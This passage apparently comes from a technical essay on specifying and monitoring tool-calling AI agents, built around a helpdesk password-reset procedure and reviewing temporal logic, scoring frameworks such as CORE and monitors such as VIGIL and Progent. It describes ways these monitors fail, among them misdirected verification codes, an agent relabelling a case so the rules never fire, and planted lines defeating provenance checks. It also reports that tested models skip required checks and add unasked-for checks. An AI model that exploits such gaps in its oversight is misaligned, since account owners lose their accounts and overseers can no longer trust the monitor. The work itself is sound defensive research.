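Expressing the matching rule requires events with variables. If check(a) means a successful check on account a, and reset(a) means a reset of account a, then the requirement that the accounts match is G(reset(a) → O check(a)) for every account a. Burattin and colleagues extend Declare so that a constraint can include a condition on the event that triggers it, a "correlation condition" that relates the two events (here, that they involve the same account), and a limit on the time between them.

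Some systems that handle data cannot require the reset to concern the same account as the check. *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management* (2021), for example, only allows conditions that compare a value with a constant. A condition can name account 4417, but it can't refer to whichever account was checked, so every customer would need a separate constraint.

The matching rule also restricts where the code goes. Let send(a, e) mean that the agent sent a code for account a to address e, and let old(a, e) mean that e was on record for that account before the conversation began. A formula is too weak if it only requires a check(a) before each reset(a), and a send(a, e) with old(a, e) before that check. An attacker could ask for two codes, one to the owner's registered address and another to the attacker's own, and enter the one they can read. Sending the first code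 would satisfy the formula even though nobody used it.

Closing this gap requires a label c for each code. A check on an account is valid only if the code the customer entered is one that went to an old address for that account:

valid(a) = check(a, c) ∧ O(send(a, e, c) ∧ old(a, e)), for some code c and address e

The matching rule is then G(reset(a) → O valid(a)). The trace has to record which code the customer entered, but it can use a serial number instead of the code's digits. It also has to record when the owner registered each address, as the result of find_account did in the run at 10:01.

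The freshness rule needs timestamps. Its time limit is G(reset(a) → O≤10 valid(a)), where O≤10 means "now or at some earlier step, at most ten minutes ago". A second formula, G(reset(a) → Y(¬reset(a) S valid(a))), prevents a check from being reused. Together they require that, at every reset, the latest valid check on the account is at most ten minutes old and has not already been used for a reset.

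Merging the two halves into one timed formula can produce a wrong result. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a timed form of alternate precedence that attaches the limit to the "since" operator, inside the Y. Read literally, this formula measures the time from the check to the step before the reset. If a customer passes the check at 10:04 and the agent's next call is a reset at 15:00, the step before the reset is the check itself, so the measured interval is zero and the formula is true.

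Writing the rule as a formula also means settling questions that the English version leaves open. "One reset per check" might mean that two successful checks in a row entitle the agent to two resets in a row. A rule that kept a running total would allow this, but the formula above doesn't, because the second reset has no new check before it. The stricter reading is safer, though an honest customer needs one more code.

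All four rules can also go into one automaton whose state consists of variables instead of a fixed set of names. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses this notation because diagrams become impractical when there are many states. Each line pairs an event with a condition that must hold before the event may happen and with an update to the variables:

| Next event | Condition | Update |
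|---|---|---|
| send_code for account a to address e, creating code c | none | if e is an old address for a, store c as good for a |
| successful check_code for a with code c | none | if c is good for a, store the time as a's check |
| reset_password on a | a has a stored check at most ten minutes old | delete a's check; add a to "sessions owed" and "notice owed" |
| end_sessions on a | none | remove a from "sessions owed" |
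| notify_owner of a | none | remove a from "notice owed" |
| close the case | "sessions owed" and "notice owed" are both empty | none |

These six lines work for any number of accounts. They also require the sessions that end to belong to the account whose password changed, which the wording of the follow-up rule doesn't. So ending the sessions of account 5120 doesn't remove the requirement to end those of account 4417.

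A specification of this kind is only as good as the match between its event names and what the software does. Schneider's example, a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including ones deep in the system. Likewise, "reset" in the reset example has to cover every way of changing a password. If the agent can also trigger an emailed reset link, as Meta says its support tool did, and the specification lists only reset_password, an attacker can use the link without violating the specification.

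### Six traces, judged rule by rule

The next table treats each rule separately to make the rules easier to compare. The order rule requires only that some successful check came before the reset. The matching and freshness rules apply to the most recent successful check before each reset, and do not apply if there was none. Unless described otherwise, every run concerns account 4417, takes a few minutes, and ends with both follow-up steps for that account.

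| Trace | Order | Matching | Freshness | Follow-up | Violation is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | kept | kept | kept | kept | never |
| Reset before the check | broken | does not apply | does not apply | kept | at the reset |
| Code sent to an address supplied in the chat | kept | broken | kept | kept | at the reset |
| Check on account 5120, reset of account 4417 | kept | broken | kept | kept | at the reset |
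| Two resets from one check | kept | kept | broken | kept | at the second reset |
| Reset, but no end_sessions | kept | kept | kept | broken | when the case closes |

A monitor that enforced only the order rule would miss four of the five faulty runs. Each of the remaining rules also catches at least one run that no other rule in the table would catch, so none of the four is redundant.

Checking each rule separately also helps whoever investigates an alarm, because it shows which rule was broken. The six-line automaton would refuse an unchecked reset, a misdirected code, a wrong account and a reused check because in each case the account has no stored check. The four refusals would look identical in a log, although a misdirected code suggests an attack and an unchecked reset may be a simple mistake by the model.

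### What a program that only blocks calls can enforce

In four of the five faulty runs, once the improper reset runs, nothing the agent does can undo the violation. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite opening part after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The order, matching and freshness rules are all safety properties.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and any unfinished run can still satisfy it. The follow-up rule behaves like this while a case is open. Just after the reset at 10:05, the owner has not received a notice, but one may arrive seconds later. De Giacomo and Vardi caution that "liveness" is not quite the right word for finite traces, because the term often means a property that no finite run can settle. Closing a case settles the follow-up rule, so the rule is better described as an obligation that must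 be met by the end of the run.

A live monitor therefore needs more than "pass" and "fail". De Giacomo and colleagues adopt four verdicts from earlier work on monitoring: permanently violated, temporarily violated, temporarily satisfied and permanently satisfied. In the proper run, the order rule is temporarily satisfied at 10:01, because a reset before the check could still break it. After the check at 10:04 it is permanently satisfied, because every later reset will have a check before it. The freshness rule is never permanently satisfied, because any later reset might come too late or reuse a check. The follow-up rule is temporarily violated at 10:05 and temporarily satisfied at 10:06, when only another reset could violate it again. With only two verdicts, a monitor would either raise a false alarm after every proper reset or raise no alarms before the case closed.

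Schneider showed that a guard can enforce only safety properties if it watches a system step by step, halts it when it is about to break a policy, and has no information about its future steps. Suppose a run is unacceptable as it stands but could still end well. The guard cannot let the run reach that point, because the system might stop there, but halting it earlier also prevents the good ending. A run that has just reached its reset, with the notice still to come, is in this position, so a guard could rule out a missing notice only by refusing every reset.

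In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, an automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it. A guard could likewise refuse every call after a reset except end_sessions and notify_owner. This would keep the agent from moving on to another task, but it would also block harmless calls, such as a second find_account. It still wouldn't make the agent call end_sessions or notify_owner.

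The last line of the six-line automaton replaces the duty with a safety property, "never close a case while something is owed", which a guard that controls the closing can enforce. However, a case may then stay open indefinitely with the owner uninformed. A monitor that can also make calls could send the notice itself, and such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Setting a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Notify the owner within five minutes of the reset" is a safety property, because nothing can repair the breach once five minutes have passed, but a guard still can't enforce it. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A program can halt the system, but it can't stop time from passing. The guard can enforce the ten-minute limit in the freshness rule because that limit restricts when an action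 may happen, not when it must, so the guard only has to refuse a reset that comes too late.

The order, matching and freshness rules make permission depend on what happened earlier in the run. Security researchers call this history-based access control, and Basin et al. (2012) say this kind of monitoring can enforce it. Schneider adds that several such monitors running together enforce all their policies, so an organisation can write, test and replace each rule separately.

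Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that it implies. A guard that refused every reset would satisfy all four rules but be useless. Testers therefore need both attacks that the specification should reject and valid runs that it should accept, including unusual ones with mistyped codes and repeated look-ups.

### Setting boundaries for a system that plans its own work

Research on business processes now uses the term "process frame" for a specification that sets the boundaries within which an automated system may decide how to proceed. Alman and colleagues build a frame from several specifications, each covering only some of the possible activities. For each specification, a program deletes from the trace every event that the specification doesn't cover, then tests whether the remaining events satisfy that specification. The trace passes if every test succeeds.

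A helpdesk agent's reset rules therefore still work when the agent does other things in the same conversation. If it looks up a delivery between the check and the reset, the reset specification does not apply to that call. A frame can also combine a fixed procedure with loose constraints. An organisation might prescribe the exact steps for sending and checking a code and leave the agent free in the rest of the conversation.

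This openness is a security risk. If the company gives the agent a new tool, such as one that adds a recovery address, no existing specification covers it and every trace that uses it passes. Alman and colleagues write that someone must decide whether activities outside the frame are allowed, forbidden or a reason to extend it. For tools that can affect an account, forbidding new ones by default is safer. The agent would then have a closed list of tools but could still choose among many sequences of calls.

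Wittlinger and colleagues extend the idea from judging runs to planning them. Their system takes an unfinished run and a frame with data and time conditions, and computes the lowest-cost way to complete the run. In their example of treating a broken hip, surgery must follow the assessment within 36 hours if the patient's temperature is no higher than 37 °C, and a patient who weighs 100 kg or more must receive at least 100 micrograms of anaesthetic at least two hours before the operation. The system turns each of these constraints into an automaton with one clock, which certain events set back to zero. In the password-reset example, a valid check would start the clock, and reset_password would be allowed only if the clock read ten minutes or less. Each account would have its own clock.

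They tested the planner on 336 combinations of artificial process models, constraints and unfinished runs. Setup took from about 2 seconds with one constraint to about 34 seconds with seven, while the search never took much more than a second. The tests show that a program can find compliant paths through a modest frame. They don't show whether an agent would follow those paths, because the planner is conventional software and no language model took part. A half-minute delay would also be awkward in a live chat. A guard does much less work because it only looks up whether the next call is permitted.

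The planner is also a poor fit for a password reset because it can break rules. When it can't satisfy every constraint, or when doing so would add more penalty points than breaking one, it breaks one and takes the penalty. In the tests, a violation added 1,000 points and each hour of waiting added 10, so the planner would break a constraint rather than wait more than 100 hours. That may be reasonable in a hospital, where guidelines conflict and doing nothing can harm the patient. But if the planner could break the order rule for a penalty, a customer whose code never arrived would eventually get a reset without one. An organisation could set penalties for breaking preferences, such as keeping the conversation short, but the agent should never be allowed to break the order, matching or freshness rules.

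Wittlinger and colleagues noticed one more effect of optimising within a frame. Because waiting loses points, the planner may choose a path on which a constraint never applies over one on which it applies and must be satisfied. The resulting trace complies with every rule, but only vacuously. The same could happen at a helpdesk that applied the four rules only to cases the agent itself had labelled "password reset". An agent that chose the label "general enquiry", whether by mistake or because the case would close sooner, could then change a password without triggering any of the rules. It is safer to trigger the rules on the password change itself, because the agent cannot relabel it.

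## How is a run judged when many different paths are acceptable?

The six steps of the reset example can be arranged in 720 orders, but only two are valid, because the first four steps have a fixed order and only end_sessions and notify_owner can swap places. Customers often ask about other things in the same conversation, though. Suppose the agent also looks up a delivery and searches the help pages, and can do either at any point. The look-up has seven possible places among the six steps, and the search then has eight, which makes 2 × 7 × 8 = 112 valid orders. A third such step would raise the total to 1,008. Unlimited retries of the code make the number infinite.

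Agents can take different paths even when the request is the same. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' traces, describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The prompts and final answers were identical, but the traces differed.

### Comparing a run with a reference path

*DynSTEER* (2026) observes that most existing evaluators compare each run with a single reference path and so penalise agents for taking legitimate alternatives.

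*AgentTrustCI* (2026), a set of tests for agents written in Java, can compare a run with its reference in two ways. Strict matching requires the run's list of tool names to equal the reference exactly. If the reference is the six-step reset that ends with notify_owner, all 112 longer orders fail because each contains two extra calls. Relaxed matching allows other calls in between, provided the reference steps appear in order. It passes 56 of the 112 and fails the other 56, in which the notice goes out before the sessions end. Those runs would fail with the message "missing required tool", even though they call every required tool.

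Relaxed matching also accepts some bad runs. An agent could call find_account, reset the password immediately, and then call send_code, check_code, reset_password again, end_sessions and notify_owner. This run passes because all six reference steps appear in the right order. A tester can prevent this by adding reset_password to *AgentTrustCI*'s list of tools that may run only once, but that would also fail a valid run in which a customer passes two checks and gets two resets. Because only tool names are compared, a run can also pass if the check failed, or if the agent checked account 5120 and then reset account 4417.

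A tester can instead supply several references. *AuditKIT* (2026) accepts a list of valid routes and uses the one that best fits the run for every score, so no result mixes two routes. Two references would cover the follow-up steps but not the delivery look-up, and *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) calls annotating every valid path "prohibitively expensive".

Checking rules avoids the need to list every valid order. The delivery look-up and the help search affect none of the variables in the six-line automaton for the reset, so all 112 orders pass, provided the reset still comes within ten minutes of the check. A monitor processes each call once, so its work grows with the length of the trace, not the number of valid orders. However, a pass or fail result gives a developer little idea of how far a failed run was from a valid one, and several researchers have tried to measure that distance.

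### How CORE scores a run

Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, describe a framework that gives each run five scores. For every test task, the tester writes a finite automaton whose events are tool calls with their arguments. Resetting account 4417 is therefore a different event from resetting account 5120, so a tester who knows the correct account in advance can require it.

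The program then feeds the run through the automaton and sorts each call into one of three kinds:

- A progress step moves the automaton to a new state.
- A self-loop is a permitted call that leaves the state as it was, such as looking something up.
- A harmful call is one for which the automaton has no transition in its current state. The program records it and leaves the state unchanged, so a later valid call can still make progress.

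Whether a call is harmful can depend on when the agent makes it. In the paper's example, a banking agent's transfer is valid only after authorisation. The program deletes self-loops from the run, so repeated look-ups don't lower most of the scores. It then compares what remains with the "golden" paths, which contain no loops or harmful calls.

Condensing the run can delete a step that matters if the tester is careless. A successful check_code changes nothing in the customer's account, so an automaton that tracked only the database's contents would drop it as a look-up. To keep the step, the tester has to give the automaton a separate state for "checked".

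In the formulas, N is the number of calls in the condensed run, and g is the number in the golden path. The edit distance d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the condensed run into the golden path. The value mₖ is 1 if the call at position k, counting from zero, is harmful, and 0 if not. Kendall's τ compares the order of the steps that the two paths share, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

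The last column scores the run described above, in which the agent also resets the password too early, as the second of seven steps.

| Metric | Formula | Early reset |
|---|---|---|
| Path Correctness | 1 − 2d / (N + g + d), for the golden path that gives the highest value | 0.86 |
| Path Correctness – Kendall's tau Composite | λ × Path Correctness + (1 − λ) × (1 + τ)/2, normally with λ = 0.5 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
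| Prefix Criticality | 1 − [(1 − β) / (1 − βᴺ)] × Σ mₖβᵏ, with a base β between 0 and 1 | 0.75 with β = 0.5 |
| Harmful-Call Rate | (Σ mₖ) / N | 0.14 |
| Efficiency | length of the longest golden path that is no longer than the run, divided by the number of calls before condensing | 0.86 |

These scores assume that every valid step changes the state, so condensing removes nothing and N is 7. The golden path has six steps, and deleting the early reset makes the run match it, so d is 1 and Path Correctness is 1 − 2/14. One call in seven is harmful. That call is at position 1, so the Prefix Criticality penalty is (0.5/0.992) × 0.5, or about 0.25. The composite depends on whether the early reset is included when order is compared, because the same call also appears later in the golden path.

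A small change in how the automaton classifies steps can change these scores substantially. If it treats find_account as a look-up, condensing deletes that step and the early reset becomes the first of six steps. Prefix Criticality then falls from 0.75 to 0.49, although the agent took the same actions.

### Why a forbidden reset needs a hard fail

In this run, someone received a new password without giving any evidence of who they were, yet the run still scored 0.86. Under CORE's rules, the automaton stays in its old state after a harmful call, as if the call had no effect. That is accurate if the tool rejected the call, but if the tool executed it, an impostor may already have access to the account while the rest of the run is scored as normal.

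No pass mark solves the problem. Suppose the tester forgot to include the delivery look-up in the automaton, and the agent makes that look-up as its second step. CORE counts the look-up as harmful because the automaton has no transition for it. The run scores 0.86 for Path Correctness, 0.14 for Harmful-Call Rate and 0.75 for Prefix Criticality, the same as the run with the early reset, so no pass mark based on these scores can fail one run and pass the other.

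The longer the run, the less one forbidden call lowers Path Correctness. If a golden path has n steps and the agent adds one forbidden call, the score is n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 when n is 99. Prefix Criticality falls less when the harmful call comes later, on the reasoning that early errors can spoil the steps after them. That may be sensible for a robot, but a 20-step run with an unchecked reset at step 10 would score 0.999 with a base of 0.5, even though the owner still loses the account.

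Averages over many runs are even less informative. Average Path Correctness is about 0.86 both for a thousand runs that each contain the early reset and for a mix of 860 perfect runs and 140 in which the agent makes no calls. Conformance, the share of runs that satisfy the specification, is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, since making no calls breaks none of the four rules.

So the security rules have to be checked first, each as pass or fail, and good behaviour elsewhere in the run should not offset a failure. *AgentTrustCI* works this way for its simpler checks. It looks for forbidden calls and forbidden repeats before it compares any sequences, and a run that fails either check fails outright.

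### What the graded scores are good for

CORE's scores distinguish an agent that makes one call too early but otherwise follows the procedure from one that makes a dozen wrong calls. A developer fixing an agent needs this distinction as well as a list of failures, because the two agents probably have different faults.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight language models, six from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI, on about ten tasks in each simulated setting. (Their text gives 14 settings, but their results table lists 15.) For comparison, they used two checks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. One tests the final state, and the other tests whether the run contains the minimum calls the request needs.

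The clearest disagreement came in the legal compliance setting, where all the final states were correct but average Path Correctness was 0.41 and the models made 3.1 harmful calls per task. In one task, the agent had to check whether a policy belonged to the terms of service and enforce it only if it did. The agent enforced the policy without checking, but the final state was correct because the policy did belong.

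A developer choosing between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini using only the benchmark's minimum-calls check would pick Qwen2.5-7B, which passed on 76.7% of tasks compared with 72.8%. But Qwen2.5-7B averaged 4.1 harmful calls, about twice GPT-4o-mini's 2.1, and its Path Correctness was lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.72.

Qwen2.5-0.5B made the fewest harmful calls, 0.7 per task, but it typically stopped after two calls and passed the minimum-calls check on only 15.9% of tasks. Counts of harmful calls should therefore be reported with a measure of completed work.

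The evidence for CORE has some weaknesses. The paper's table gives success rates of only 20% and 22% in the robot farm setting, so the ordinary checks also caught most of the failures there, although the text says that the benchmark's scores stay high while CORE's fall. The experiments also did not compare the five scores with human judgements of which runs were dangerous. The models were small even for 2025, so the results are an outdated description of what agents do.

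The framework also has a more lenient variant, which repairs the run by deleting each harmful call or replacing it with a permitted look-up, then uses the repaired versions as extra references. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's Path Correctness from 0.46 to 0.65, which suggests that much of its path was sound apart from the harmful calls. That helps someone debugging the model, but the variant would also raise the early reset's score from 0.86 to 0.87, when a security test should lower it.

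### Pruning a tree of valid paths

*Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generates all the valid paths and rules paths out as the agent works. A person first marks which tools depend on which others. A program then works out every order that respects those dependencies, including orders in which the agent calls several tools at once, and arranges them as a tree.

One example is a request for slides about the year's most popular film. The agent has to create a presentation, find the film ranking, look up the film's details and turn the details into slides. It needs the ranking before it can look up the details, and it needs both the details and the presentation before it can make the slides. This gives five valid paths, three with one call at a time and two in which the agent creates the presentation alongside another call. If the agent starts by finding the ranking on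 its own, three paths remain. If it then creates the presentation on its own, only one is left. The agent fails the task if it makes a call that matches no remaining path.

The tree passes or fails each step, and it would easily accept end_sessions and notify_owner in either order. But each path contains a fixed set of calls, so an extra find_account or a second attempt at the code matches no branch. This method would therefore fail a run in which an honest customer mistyped the code.

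In the film example, one tool depends on another because it needs the other's output. A password reset needs the account number from find_account but no output from check_code. A tree built only from output dependencies would contain 60 orders of the six reset steps, counting only those with one call at a time, and 58 of them would break the order rule or the follow-up rule. Whoever marks the dependencies has to add the ones that exist only for security, because the tools will work without them.

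Yu and colleagues also measured how often agents took an optimal path, meaning one with the fewest rounds of calls. On tasks with several tools, GPT-4o had the highest rate at 41.1%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 39.4%. These models date from 2024. The measure favors speed, but in a password reset, sending the notice and ending the sessions in the same round saves a moment without making the run more compliant.

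### Alignments from process mining

Researchers in process mining faced the same problem long before language models could call tools. They study business processes using the event records that business software keeps. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) lists rules and alignments among the main techniques for comparing such records with a prescribed process. Rules include Declare constraints, while an alignment finds the permitted path closest to what happened.

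Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, describe the method as moving through the trace and the process model side by side. In a synchronous move, both take the same step. In a log move, the trace contains a step that the model doesn't allow at that point. In a model move, the model requires a step that the trace lacks. Here is the run with the early reset:

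| Trace | Model | Move |
|---|---|---|
| find_account | find_account | synchronous |
| reset_password | – | log |
| send_code | send_code | synchronous |
| check_code | check_code | synchronous |
| reset_password | reset_password | synchronous |
| end_sessions | end_sessions | synchronous |
| notify_owner | notify_owner | synchronous |

The best alignment is the one with the lowest total penalty, and the analyst sets the penalty for each move. An extra look-up might add nothing, an extra reset 100 points and a missing code check 1,000. This is more flexible than CORE's edit distance, which counts every mismatch as one edit. The result is still a number, so a security rule needs its own pass-or-fail check here too.

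An alignment also shows which steps were out of place, although more than one explanation may fit. Suppose the agent resets the password once, just before the check. One alignment marks the reset as too early, with a log move for the actual reset and a model move for the missing one after the check. Another marks the check as too late. Both alignments contain two mismatches, so if all mismatches have equal weight, a program could report either.

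Language-model researchers have begun to adopt the technique. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) aligns a model's reasoning steps with a reference trace and penalizes each mismatch.

The main drawback of alignments is computing time. Schwanen and van der Aalst studied Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark how far each branch of a process has got. After a reset, for example, one token would wait at end_sessions and another at notify_owner. The difficulty of finding the best alignment depends on the kind of model:

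| Process model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Safe and sound workflow nets, a standard form for business processes | PSPACE-complete |
| Process trees, built from nested blocks such as "in sequence" and "in parallel" | NP-complete |
| Process trees in which each activity appears only once | polynomial |
| Models in which the number of tokens never exceeds a fixed limit | polynomial |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard.

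Parallel work is the main reason a run is hard to judge. When several branches run at once, their steps can interleave in a huge number of orders, and if the same activity appears in more than one branch, the program can't tell which branch a recorded step belongs to. For process trees in general, even deciding whether a trace fits the model is NP-complete.

The password reset avoids this difficulty because it never needs more than two tokens, even with retries, so a program can find its best alignment in polynomial time. The results matter more for an organisation that wants to align its agents' traces with a large process that has many parallel branches. They describe the worst case, and Schwanen and van der Aalst leave it to later work to find out how often real models are that hard. A guard only looks up whether the next call is permitted, which doesn't require an alignment, so the search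 for the nearest valid path can wait until after the run.

### When a safe run fails

A specification can also be too narrow. Suppose a customer loses access to their email, so a member of staff repeats the original identity check and records the result, and the agent then resets the password. NIST accepts that kind of evidence, but the trace contains no check_code, so the order rule fails the run. The monitor applied the rule correctly, but the rule's author didn't foresee this case.

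*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage narrow rules can do. The researchers collected 152 runs of agents that use "skills" (packages of instructions and tools) and labelled 72 as violations of the skill's written policy and 80 as benign. They then compared their own monitor, which applies rules to the whole trace, with other systems, including Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls.

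| System | Violations caught (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL, rules over the whole trace | 69 | 8 |
| Progent, a list of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |

All 47 of Progent's false alarms were harmless calls missing from its list, because the policies rarely named every safe command, file path or argument. The narrow list didn't add security either, since it missed 32 violations that depended on what had happened earlier in the run.

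Li and colleagues combine the two kinds of mistake into a balanced enforcement error, the average of the share of violations missed and the share of benign runs flagged. On these runs, the error is about 7% for VIGIL and 52% for Progent, compared with 50% for flagging runs at random.

These figures come from the team that built VIGIL, which also chose and labelled the runs. The team chose cases that depend on the order of events and the values passed between them, which a list of permitted calls can't express. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to identify the violation, Progent's results were much closer to VIGIL's. Progent caught 285 violations and raised 49 false alarms, while VIGIL caught 298 and raised 35.

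Rules over the whole trace can cause false alarms too. One policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the version VIGIL enforced omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. In the reset example, a rule against repeated code requests could also cause false alarms if its author left out "more than five times in an hour".

### Measuring false alarms

To measure false alarms, a tester needs a set of runs that people have judged safe without seeing the monitor's verdict. If the specification supplied the labels, the false alarm rate would be zero by definition. The tester replays the runs through the monitor and calculates the share it flags. Kekatos and colleagues call this share the benign firing rate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports a similar measure, the benign-block rate, for guards that act on out-of-date information.

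The set of harmless runs has to be large enough to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Kekatos and colleagues' general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, but with only 123 such runs, the 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. The tester should also break the rate down by type of work. In the banking tasks, the same rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because honest customers also move money. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 11.1% of harmless runs but caught 16.5% of attacks.

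Testing a monitor on pairs of runs that differ in one respect also helps. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* uses paired scenarios in which something changes before the agent acts, and the change makes the action wrong in only some of them. For the reset, one pair might have the reset nine minutes after the check in one run and eleven minutes after it in the other. In a second pair, one run might have a failed check followed by a successful one, and the other a failed check followed directly by a reset. A monitor is too strict if it flags both runs in a pair and too loose if it passes both.

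An agent may find another permitted route after a refusal, so a flagged replay does not necessarily mean that the customer would go unhelped. For example, an agent that has let a check expire could send a new code, which would delay the customer by a minute. If the agent gave up instead, the customer would remain locked out.

The balanced error gives equal weight to a missed violation and a blocked honest run, but the two are rarely equally harmful. A stolen account is usually worse than a delayed reset, but honest customers are far more common than thieves. A monitor with VIGIL's error rates, given 10,000 honest resets and ten attacks, would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten of the attacks. Roughly one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, and staff reviewing them all might soon start approving the flagged resets without looking.

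When a safe run fails, changing the rule covers more cases than adding that exact path to a list of exceptions, because the next unforeseen run would fail as well. For the customer who lost access to their email, the order rule could accept either a successful check_code or a recorded identity check by staff. The new evidence must be as hard to fake as the old. Kekatos and colleagues tried rules that took account of where a value, such as a payee, had come from. These rules separated attacks from honest runs better than the general rules did, but a single line planted by an attacker defeated the simplest version on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the look-up that produced it removed this weakness without adding false alarms. The reset rule should therefore accept a staff check only from the record written by the staff's own software, never from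 a chat message claiming that the check took place.

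## Can a language model write the rules or do the checking?

Writing formulas like those for the password reset takes someone who knows both the procedure and the notation. Few helpdesk managers can read temporal logic, and a company may have hundreds of procedures, so it may want a language model to do the work. The model could translate a written procedure into a specification, which only has to be done once, so people have time to test the result. It could instead judge the traces itself, but it would do this on every run, usually with nobody checking the verdict.

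### Translating a written policy

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a written policy into rules for AGENT-C, their guard for agents that call tools. The policy came from the retail half of τ-bench and tells the agent, for example, to identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Along with the policy, the researchers gave the model a description of every tool, one worked example of a rule, and a list of facts that a rule could look up, such as who owns an order.

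They tested the rules on an agent running on a small model, Qwen3-8B, with the benchmark's ordinary customers. Every run conformed, and the agent completed 42.11% of the tasks, the same share as with hand-written rules.

This is weak evidence that the translation was accurate. The paper doesn't report how many rules were right or wrong. A guard that blocks everything its rules forbid produces 100% conformance with those rules even if they are wrong, so the result was guaranteed if the researchers scored the runs against the generated rules. Kamath and colleagues also tested the generated rules only on ordinary retail tasks, in which customers give an agent little reason to do what a faulty rule would wrongly allow. They had written 17 hostile retail tasks, including one in which a customer tries to return someone else's order, but didn't test the generated rules on them.

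The paper describes one kind of error, the model's tendency to add unnecessary checks. It also prints one generated rule next to its hand-written counterpart and calls both correct, but the generated rule, as printed, is less strict. Both rules cover get_user_details, a tool that looks up a customer's record. The hand-written rule requires an earlier identification that returned the same user ID the agent is now asking for. The generated rule requires a successful identification but accepts any user ID in the request. A caller could identify themselves as one customer and have the agent open another's record. This is the same mismatch as in the reset example, where the agent checks account 5120 and then resets account 4417.

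The six unnecessary checks in the same rule are also faulty. Each requires the agent to look up the customer's record before using a particular tool that changes orders. The model joined the checks with "or", and each one passes if the agent never uses its tool, so the group fails only when an agent uses all six tools without first looking up the record.

People make such mistakes too. The same policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The researchers' own rule, which they call a faithful translation, accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It omits the word "existing", so an invented card number would pass unless another rule or the refund tool checks that the card exists.

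### What the model never sees

A company's procedures are usually in Word files or PDFs, which a converter has to turn into text before a model can translate them. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), Zhao, Pandey and Misra of Amazon measured what this conversion loses. They collected policy documents in which the author had marked only some requirements with red text or a highlight, and asked a model to list the marked ones. They checked each list against the formatting data in the files and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the list that was right with the share of marked requirements the model found.

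| How the researchers converted the document | F1 over 76 documents |
|---|---|
| Their own parser, which labels the formatting | 0.690 |
| docx2python, which keeps formatting as HTML | 0.586 |
| Docling, a converter that produces text for language models | 0.150 |
| Plain text | 0.075 |

With Docling's output, the model often guessed. It wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, compared with 1.1% with the researchers' parser. The text looked complete, so nothing warned the user. All six models the team tried scored very low with plain text.

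Removing the highlights alone lowered the average score per document by 0.302, and removing the colours lowered it by 0.262. Removing bold, italics or strikethrough made almost no difference. That finding is specific to this task, which was only to identify what the author had emphasised. A lost strikethrough matters more when someone is translating a procedure into rules. If the reset procedure shows "60 minutes" crossed out and "10 minutes" beside it, a converter that drops the strikethrough leaves both limits in the text with nothing to show which one applies.

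Tracked changes in Word can cause the same problem. Across 28 recorded edits, plain-text conversion lost the value in 16 and kept only the outdated value in three. The sample is small, and Zhao and colleagues don't base a claim on it. Still, an outdated time limit would produce a well-formed rule that enforces the old policy.

Colour matters a great deal to a translator if the document says that steps in red are compulsory and the rest are advice, but less if every requirement becomes a rule anyway. Of about 6,460 documents that the team scanned, 32.8% contained deliberate red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence stating an obligation. Ordinary code can recover these marks, but including them roughly doubles the amount of text the language model has to read.

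### Catching a faulty rule

The most direct way to test a rule is to compare its results with labels that someone has assigned to a set of traces by hand. The labeller should decide whether the procedure permits each trace before seeing the rule. A program then applies the rule to the same traces, and any disagreement points to a mistake in the rule, the label or the procedure. The set should include unusual valid runs as well as violations.

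Labelled traces also test the monitor that will apply the rule. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a monitor that rewrites the formula after every step to express what the rest of the trace must satisfy. One version restarts from the original formula after each final verdict so that it can count repeated violations. Suppose the order rule is "no reset until a check succeeds, or no reset at all". The successful check at 10:04 permanently satisfies this rule, so the monitor restarts with no record of the check and wrongly flags the reset at 10:05. Although the rule is correct, testing the monitor on one labelled trace of a correct run would expose the problem. The rule writer could fix it by recording a lasting fact, "this customer has passed a check", and requiring that fact at every reset.

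The labelled traces may be too few or too similar to reveal errors in the rule. Programmers check for this kind of gap with mutation testing. The tester makes a small deliberate error in the rule and runs the traces again. If no verdict changes, the traces cannot detect that error.

| Deliberate error | Trace that should now get the wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| The check may concern any account | Check on account 5120, reset of account 4417 |
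| The code may go to any address | Code sent to an address supplied in the chat |
| One check permits any number of resets | Two resets from one check |
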